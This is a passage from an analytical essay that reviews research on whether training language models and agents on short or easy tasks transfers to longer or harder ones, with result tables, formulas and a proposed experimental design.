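| Longest chain in training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
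|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 83 | 35 | 20 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 83 | 39 | 18 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 86 | 56 | 29 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 85 | 56 | 38 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 85 | 57 | 40 | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 86 | 59 | 36 | 19 | 10 | 2 |

Training on chains of up to two problems raised success on chains of four from 7% to 12%, while training on single problems did not help with chains of three or more. The benefit shrank as the chains got longer, and even the final model solved only 2% of chains of eight. The order of training also mattered. Training only on chains of five, or on a random mix of lengths, did not improve success on long chains when given the same amount of computation.

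Some of the fall in success along each row is unavoidable, because each extra problem is another chance to fail. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose removing this effect by comparing an agent's success rate on the whole task with the rate predicted from its success on each stage. An agent that makes a repair correctly 80% of the time should complete four independent repairs 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something about the longer task is making the work harder. The researchers call the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates the horizon residual.

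Based on its single-problem score, the untrained model in the table should solve 69% of chains of two problems, but its actual success rate was half that. After training on chains of up to five, the predicted rate was 74% and the actual rate was 59%. On chains of five, the actual rate was one-eleventh of the predicted rate before training and one-fifth after. Single-problem accuracy hardly changed, so most of the improvement must have come from handling chains better, for example by keeping track of earlier answers.

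### Did chains help with harder single problems?

Motwani and colleagues also tested their model on single problems from harder collections. Its average score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about one and a half correct answers to three. Training on single grade-school problems raised the score to 6.9%. On MATH-500, a set of contest problems, the score rose from 64% to 69%, compared with 66% after single-problem training. The score on a propositional logic test rose more, from 23% to 47%, while scores on geometry and a simulation game fell slightly.

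*R-Horizon* (2025) tested the same idea on a stronger model with 7 billion parameters, using chains of harder maths problems. The figures below are percentages, and the first column averages four sets of single problems, including both AIME papers.

| Training | Single problems | AIME 2024, single problems | Chains of eight MATH-500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 48.3 | 11.8 |
| Single problems | 74.3 | 57.9 | 8.4 |
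| Chains of two | 76.1 | 65.4 | 21.4 |
| Chains of four | 73.7 | 62.9 | 50.6 |
| Mix of one to four | 72.8 | 57.1 | 47.8 |

Training on chains of two problems raised the AIME 2024 score by 7.5 points over ordinary training, but it raised the average over all four sets by less than two points. With longer chains, that average was slightly lower than with ordinary training. Training on chains therefore sometimes helps with harder single problems, but the gain is small and depends on the length of the chain.

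The last column is clearer evidence of short-to-long transfer. Training on chains of four raised success on chains of eight from 12% to 51%, while training on single problems reduced it. The model trained on single problems solved 96% of the MATH-500 problems one at a time. At that rate, it would be expected to solve about 70% of chains of eight, but it solved 8%.

### Robots that learn to walk further

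*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies agents that have to reach a chosen place, so a task's length is the distance to the goal. The paper defines a system as generalizing over the horizon if being optimal for every pair of nearby points makes it optimal for every pair, however far apart.

They proved that this is possible for a system that chooses the same action whether it is heading for a distant goal or for a point on the best route there. Suppose a robot can reach any goal within 10 metres from any starting place. A goal 20 metres away has a halfway point within 10 metres, and the robot takes the same, correct action for both. The same argument then extends its range to 40 metres, 80 metres and so on. The proof assumes that the robot handles every nearby goal perfectly and that distance is measured so that a detour is never shorter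 than the direct route.

Real systems succeed less often each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the fraction of the success rate that remains after a doubling. If η is 0.8, a robot that always succeeds at 10 metres succeeds 80% of the time at 20 metres and 51% at 80 metres. If η is 0.5, it succeeds only 13% of the time at 80 metres. On a simple navigation task, the best method had an η of about 0.8. Myers and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on farther ones. Every method's success rate fell with distance, and the size of the drop depended on the learning algorithm and the network design.

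*On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that systems of this kind also generalize better to longer tasks if they do more computation. But software tasks lack the structure that the proof relies on, because a coding agent has no map for measuring how far it is from a working program, and training can't cover every possible small repair.

### Coding agents on jobs longer than their training

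Mehta and colleagues provide the most direct test for agents that do professional work. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 coding tasks built by their employer, Surge AI. None of the training tasks was as long as those in SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 jobs such as building a clone of an existing product. Experts estimated that these jobs would take a person up to 400 hours, and the agents had up to 10 hours to run.

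The model completed 1 of the 20 jobs before training and 5 afterwards. Its scores also rose on five other benchmarks, including from 60% to 65% on one similar to its training tasks and from 1% to 12% on one with harder and longer tasks. Four extra successes out of 20 could be luck, and each benchmark score comes from a single run, but the combined improvement across the benchmarks is statistically significant.

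The model seems to have learned how to finish a job. On one benchmark, the median failed attempt before training still passed 86% of the tests of the new feature. In one case, the untrained model built a feature with 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model met every requirement. A habit of checking the specification could be equally useful on a one-hour task and a 400-hour one, but it would help less on a long task that needs an insight.

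Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Marathoner*, take the opposite view, that an agent will learn to work for ten hours only if its training includes tasks that take hours. They measure length by lines of new code and by the agent's running time. Half of their ordinary tasks needed over 1,000 new lines, and they made longer ones by joining five tasks. Adding the joined tasks to the training raised the model's score on FrontierSWE, a set of 17 hard problems, from 22.7 to 24.9.

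That gain is less than half of one problem's share of the score. The comparison also doesn't test their claim, because the version without joined tasks had trained on long ones too. They would have needed a version trained only on short tasks. Their five joined tasks also come from unrelated projects, so five people could do them at once. By METR's rule, such a job is no longer than its longest part, whereas the problems in a Motwani chain have to be solved in order.

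In software, agents do much worse when the parts of a task depend on each other. On ChainSWE, a test by Peng and colleagues with 304 bugs arranged in sequences, agents fixed 59% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, but only 37% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Training only on single bugs gives an agent no practice at working with code that contains its own earlier mistakes. *CrossEnv* (2026), which measures length by the number of services an agent has to coordinate, moves from tasks in one service to tasks across several and reports some transfer to longer workflows.

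### Learning when to stop

Training on short tasks can also teach an agent to stop too soon. *Reasoning Cache* (2026), which measures length in tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), explains that a model trained with a fixed token limit is rewarded only if it finishes within the limit, so it learns to stop at around that length even when a test allows it much longer.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found the same problem in agents that learned from recorded attempts. Agents trained only on recordings of up to about 4,000 tokens gave up too early, while those trained on recordings of up to 16,000 often carried on too long. On one task, an agent trained on recordings of up to 8,000 tokens succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, while the 16,000-token agent succeeded in 3 of 8 and took nearly twice as many steps. In some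 of its failures on another task, the 16,000-token agent had a working script but broke it while trying to fix a small formatting flaw. These samples are small, but they suggest that training on longer recordings can make an agent worse at short tasks.

### Where human time is missing

Only two of these studies, by Mehta and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, use a test with published human times. Both use SWE-Marathon, whose times are expert estimates, and neither gives human times for its training tasks. The studies otherwise measure length in digits, chained problems, metres, tokens, lines of code or the agent's running time, none of which converts reliably into hours of human work.

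Unlike human time, some of these measures depend on how well the agent performs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80, so a long run may result from mistakes rather than a demanding task.

OpenAI's Alexander Wei gave times for top humans of 0.1 minutes for a grade-school maths problem and 10 minutes for an AIME problem. By those figures, Motwani and colleagues trained a model on chains of problems that take roughly half a minute at most, and doubled its score on AIME problems, which take 20 times as long. But AIME problems also need harder mathematics, and the model still failed nine out of ten of them.

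To test whether training on short tasks prepares a model for long ones, researchers could train one copy of a model on tasks that take people under 15 minutes and another on tasks of up to four hours, using the same amount of computing, then test both on tasks that take people a day or more. No public study appears to have run this experiment, and without it outsiders can't tell whether the growth in METR's time horizons comes from transfer or from companies training on ever longer tasks. As Zhang and colleagues note, the companies with the strongest models rarely disclose how they train them.

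The starting model also complicates the result. Moonshot AI had used reinforcement learning on large numbers of synthetic agent tasks for an earlier Kimi model. If it did the same for Kimi K2.7 Code, the model may have practised on long tasks before Mehta and colleagues gave it short ones.

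## Is going from short to long the same as going from easy to hard?

Training on short chains of problems can help a model solve longer chains of the same kind. Easy-to-hard generalization would mean that a model trained on easy problems also solves hard ones. When difficulty is measured by human completion time, these two kinds of transfer look the same, because every longer task counts as harder.

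### Two axes

A task's human time is roughly its number of steps multiplied by the average time per step. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(human time) = log(number of steps) + log(average time per step)

METR's scale records only the total time a task takes. An eight-hour task could consist of 480 one-minute steps, 16 half-hour steps or two four-hour steps. Time per step is also an imperfect sign of how hard a step is. Reading a long file is slow but easy, while a clever trick may take only minutes for the few people who think of it.

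| | Few steps | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy steps | Find the highest common factor of 21,385 and 2,961 | Solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks |
| Hard steps | Solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 exactly | Solve Robust CBC, the hardest task in Cybench |

Both tasks in the "few steps" column come from *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of computer-generated maths problems. Finding the common factor, 329, takes three divisions. The usual way to solve the equation is to list the fractions that could be roots and test each one, but this fails because the root isn't a fraction. Substituting x = t − 2/t gives a quadratic in t⁵, and the answer, 2^0.6 − 2^0.4 (about 0.196), follows in a few lines. Robust CBC needs several separate ideas about cryptography.

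In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving ten disks takes at least 1,023 moves, but a simple rule determines each one.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle called River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. With ten disks it made its first mistake at around move 100, while in River Crossing it went wrong after about four moves. Ranking the two puzzles by number of moves would have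 put them in the wrong order of difficulty for the model.

Shojaee and colleagues warn against comparing difficulty across puzzles, because the models may have seen few River Crossing solutions in training. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the number of moves measures the work of carrying out a solution, not the difficulty of finding one. In its preliminary tests, models that could answer with a program nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. A short program replaces the long list of moves, so the number of steps a model needs also depends on its tools.

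### The case that they are the same

*Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025), a proposal for ordering training data, claims that the number of reasoning steps captures difficulty "in its purest form". Its example compares 2 + 3 with an algebra problem that needs substitution, factorisation and simplification. But the algebra problem has both more steps and harder ones, so the example doesn't separate the number of steps from their difficulty.

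A better argument is that a longer task is more likely to contain a hard step. If one step in every 100 is hard for AI systems, the chance of at least one hard step is about 10% in a 10-step task, 63% in a 100-step task, and 99% in a 500-step task, so nearly every long task is also hard. A system could still learn the hard steps from short tasks, since 10,000 ten-step tasks contain about 1,000 of them, and then use what it learned in long tasks.

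Planning may also matter more as tasks get longer. Someone doing ten steps can keep the whole job in mind, but with 500 they have to choose an order, remember earlier decisions and notice when one part breaks another. If so, length is itself a kind of difficulty, and practice on long tasks should help with hard problems that need a plan. Motwani and colleagues found some sign of this in their model trained on chains of grade-school problems. Its score rose from 67% to 73% on a harder version of GSM-Symbolic, a set of individual word problems, and from 43% to 52% on an even harder version.

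The strong link between human time and AI failure across METR's whole suite also supports this view.

### The case that they differ

To get through a long series of easy steps, a system must stay accurate and repair its mistakes. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, which takes 127 moves. The model made an illegal move at step 23, continued without correcting it, and reported the puzzle solved at move 63.

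When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point. If the task had needed just one idea, giving it away would have removed most of the difficulty.

Some failures on larger problems come from skipping steps. In *OMEGA*, the model DeepSeek-R1 had to find the rank of a matrix, which takes a long but routine calculation. In its wrong answers, calculation fell from about 65% of the written reasoning for the smallest matrices to below 40% for the largest, and guesses took its place. The calculations it still did were more accurate than those for smaller matrices.

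Practicing routine steps doesn't necessarily help a model come up with a new idea. The *OMEGA* team used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it in three ways.

| Test | Example | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| The same method on more complex problems | Count the rectangles in a 12-sided figure after training on 8-sided ones | Up 53 points on logic puzzles but only 8 on geometry |
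| Two trained methods combined | Find the common factor of two polynomials after practising common factors and polynomial roots separately | Little gain in almost every case |
| A new method | Solve the equation in the table above after practising the fraction method | Near zero in most cases |

On one of the new-method tests, the untrained model did unusually well, and training made its performance worse. Training had presumably made the model more likely to use the familiar method. The first test resembles short-to-long transfer, and the last tests the kind of easy-to-hard generalization that matters for unsolved problems.

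A simple formula shows where the two kinds of transfer separate. If a task has n routine steps and needs one idea, then

P(success) = g × pⁿ

where p is the chance of getting each routine step right and g is the chance of finding the idea. Training on short, routine tasks can bring pⁿ close to 1, but if g is 5%, the system will still fail 95% of the time.

Short-to-long and easy-to-hard transfer should therefore coincide when the same method works at every length and the model has learned every idea the long tasks need, either from the short tasks or earlier. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) presents a theoretical case and tests it. Models trained on a mix that included simple examples learned a step-by-step procedure and solved problems more complex than any in their training, while models trained only on the complex problems learned nothing useful.

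Going from short to long should differ from going from easy to hard when a test contains long tasks made only of easy steps, or short tasks that need an idea that is new to the model.

### Two studies from 2024

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much a model loses if people can label only easy examples. They measured hardness in seven ways: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, the number of reasoning steps, and how badly smaller models did on the question. They then compared a model's scores on hard questions after it had seen easy examples, hard examples or none:

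supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 59% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples give 90% of the improvement that the hard ones do. For Llama-2-70b, a Meta model from 2023, that share was between 70% and 100% with up to ten examples in the prompt.

| Questions | Easy and hard examples | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| School science | Grades 3–5 and grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
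| Science and maths exams | High school and college | 97% ± 59 |
| General knowledge | 1–2 and 4–5 reasoning steps | 72% ± 93 |
| Grade-school maths | 2–3 and 6–11 reasoning steps | 79% ± 60 |

The two rows that use the number of steps have the lowest figures, but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether length is the harder gap to cross. The general knowledge result is consistent with easy examples being useless and also with their being better than hard ones.

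Recovery also fell as the gap widened. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

Hase and colleagues think the examples mostly drew out knowledge the model already had. Llama-2-70b solved 5% of the grade-school maths problems with no examples and 56% with eight. Eight worked examples are unlikely to teach a model arithmetic, but they can show it how to use the arithmetic it knows. If they are right, there should be little transfer to problems that need an idea the model doesn't have.

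In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the MATH collection of competition problems, which are graded from level 1 to level 5. They used human solutions and labels only for levels 1 to 3. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than writing one, so a judge trained on easy problems might still work on hard ones. They trained a reward model (a model that scores answers) to check each step of solutions to easy problems, then used it to score solutions to problems at every level.

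This worked in two ways. A model with 34 billion parameters wrote 1,024 solutions to each of 500 test problems. A vote among the solutions, weighted by the scores, gave the right answer to 52.5% of the problems. A smaller model, trained by reinforcement learning with the scores as part of its reward, reached 34.0%, compared with the previous best of 33.0% for a similar model trained on all five levels.

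Most of the smaller model's gain came from the easy problems, though. Its accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5, about three more problems out of 260. Voting gave better evidence of transfer, because the reward model's scores helped more on the harder problems. Using a reward model trained on introductory programming problems to pick the best of 16 programs also raised success on harder ones, from 6% to 10.7% at interview level and from 1% to 3% at contest level.

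### What later studies found

Later results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, list five earlier studies that variously concluded that easy training data works well, that hard data works better, or that models improve mainly at the level they trained on. Their own experiments support the last of these conclusions. They ranked the questions in six test collections by difficulty, using item response theory and the results of thousands of language models, and split each collection into ten groups.

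A model trained on one group at a time and tested on the other nine improved most on the neighbouring groups. On distant groups, it sometimes did worse than with no training. Each group was small (about 130 questions for grade-school maths), which may have limited what the model could learn.

Results from reinforcement learning are similar. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that training on easy problems raised a model's accuracy on medium problems from 27% to 43%, a slightly larger gain than on the easy ones. Accuracy on hard problems rose from 0.3% to 1.2%. The difficulty labels are doubtful, because language models generated the problems and the supposedly advanced postgraduate topics turned out to be the easiest.

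In *POPE* (2026), a model trained on 256 easy and 256 hard problems together at first improved faster on the hard problems than a model trained only on the hard ones, but it levelled off at a lower success rate. In *Chart-RL* (2026), training on easy chart questions slightly lowered a model's score on a separate benchmark, from about 35.2 to 34.8, while training on hard questions raised it to 41.1.

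Harder problems are not always better for training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on a single problem each and examined which internal features this strengthened. Problems of medium difficulty strengthened features for working through a procedure, such as substituting and simplifying. Hard problems strengthened features for connecting phrases, so the model wrote longer answers without calculating more. A model can therefore learn to produce long work without learning to do the difficult steps in it.

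Some training improves performance on both long tasks and hard tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the score of the coding agent in *T1* (2026) by 4.3 points on a benchmark of long tasks and 9.7 points on a benchmark of hard tasks. The two benchmarks use different scoring, and the developers changed several parts of the training together, so the result doesn't show that practice on long tasks helped with hard ones, or the reverse.

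### What if they had timed people?

None of these studies ordered tasks by how long they take people. Hase and colleagues came closest, naming "it takes people longer" as one sign of a hard problem, but their datasets did not include completion times.

Human times would show how large the gaps between easy and hard problems are. In the grade-school maths test, easy problems had two or three steps and hard ones six to eleven. If every step takes the same time, a typical hard problem takes a little over three times as long, which is less than two doublings. METR's suite spans almost 17 doublings. The step from third grade to college is large in years of schooling, but a multiple-choice question may take a prepared student about a minute at either level. A high recovery rate across these gaps is weak evidence of a high rate when going from ten-minute tasks to day-long ones.

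Human completion times might also show which stand-ins for length are any good. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with AI difficulty in grade-school maths, but −0.08 in competition maths, where the length of the written answer had a correlation of 0.56. Human times in competition maths could track either measure.

### An experiment to separate them

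An experimenter could fill all four cells of the first table with tasks, train a model on one cell and test it on the other three. Short tasks could take people under 15 minutes and long tasks four to eight hours. The two groups would be at least four doublings apart, so one timed attempt per task would usually be enough to put it in the right group. At METR's rate of $143.61 an hour, timing 200 long tasks at six hours each would cost about $170,000. Comparing 3-minute tasks with 30-minute ones would be cheaper but less informative, because longer tasks in that range are only slightly harder for AI.

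The second measure has to be independent of length. One candidate is the share of skilled people who fail to complete a task's hardest step within a fixed time when given correct work for all the earlier steps. METR's human completion times exclude these failures.

The untrained model should also have the same pass rate on the long, easy tasks as on the short, hard tasks. If it passes 20% of each, a difference after training can't come from one group having been harder at the start. The table shows what training on short, easy tasks might do.

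| Gain on long, easy tasks | Gain on short, hard tasks | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The two kinds of transfer go together |
| Large | Small | The model gained stamina but no new ideas |
| Small | Large | The model could already find the ideas, but long work needs its own practice |
| Small | Small | Neither kind of transfer works from this starting point |

A large gain on both long, easy tasks and short, hard tasks could still be two separate improvements. Training another copy of the model on long, easy tasks would help to check, since being able to work for longer shouldn't by itself help with short, hard tasks.

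The long, hard cell tests the planning argument. If length and hardness act independently, then

success on long, hard = (long, easy × short, hard) / short, easy

If the success rates on the right-hand side are 50%, 24% and 80%, the predicted success rate is 15%. A much lower measured rate would mean that hard steps become harder inside a long task.

*Tape* (2026) ran a small test of this kind. It trained agents on puzzles built from rows of cells that change by a fixed rule, with 32 steps per attempt. The best agent succeeded 8.2% of the time. Doubling the number of steps lowered this to 7.8%, and unfamiliar rules alone lowered it to 5.6%. The formula predicts 5.3% for both changes together, and the actual figure was 4.8%. Unfamiliar rules lowered the success rate more than extra steps did, but an unfamiliar rule isn't necessarily a harder one, and a fall is difficult to measure when success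 rates are this low.

Finally, the experimenter needs a copy of the model trained directly on each cell to calculate how much of the possible gain transferred. For long, hard tasks, that training would probably need partial credit.

### Supervising with short, checkable tasks

A task can be hard to solve and easy to check. Anyone with a calculator can put 0.196 into the equation in the first table and see that it nearly works, even if they would never have thought of the substitution. Supervisors who want short, checkable tasks can therefore include hard ones, which would give a model practice with a kind of difficulty that routine short tasks lack.

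People can also supervise long tasks made of easy steps, since they can check the work partway through. But checking each part separately misses faults that appear only when the parts are combined. For example, the agents on ChainSWE fixed far fewer bugs when they had to build on their own changes. Supervisors would therefore need some tasks in which early mistakes cause problems later.

The least certain case is a long, hard task whose result nobody can check quickly, such as choosing a research direction. Supervision on easy tasks might be enough if the model already has the knowledge and only needs prompting to use it, as Hase and colleagues suggest. They could test this only on questions with known answers, and they say their results may not hold for unsolved scientific questions.

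Success on hard tasks does not guarantee success on easy ones, either. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, Kordi and colleagues found that training on the hardest questions made a model worse at easy ones. A supervisor who tests a model only on long or hard tasks could miss this decline.

Another option is to make a hard problem easier without changing its answer. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrote problems a model couldn't solve as multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions. The model found correct solutions in those formats, learned from them, and did better on the original problems. But the choices have to include the right answer, so the method can't supply labels for problems nobody has solved.
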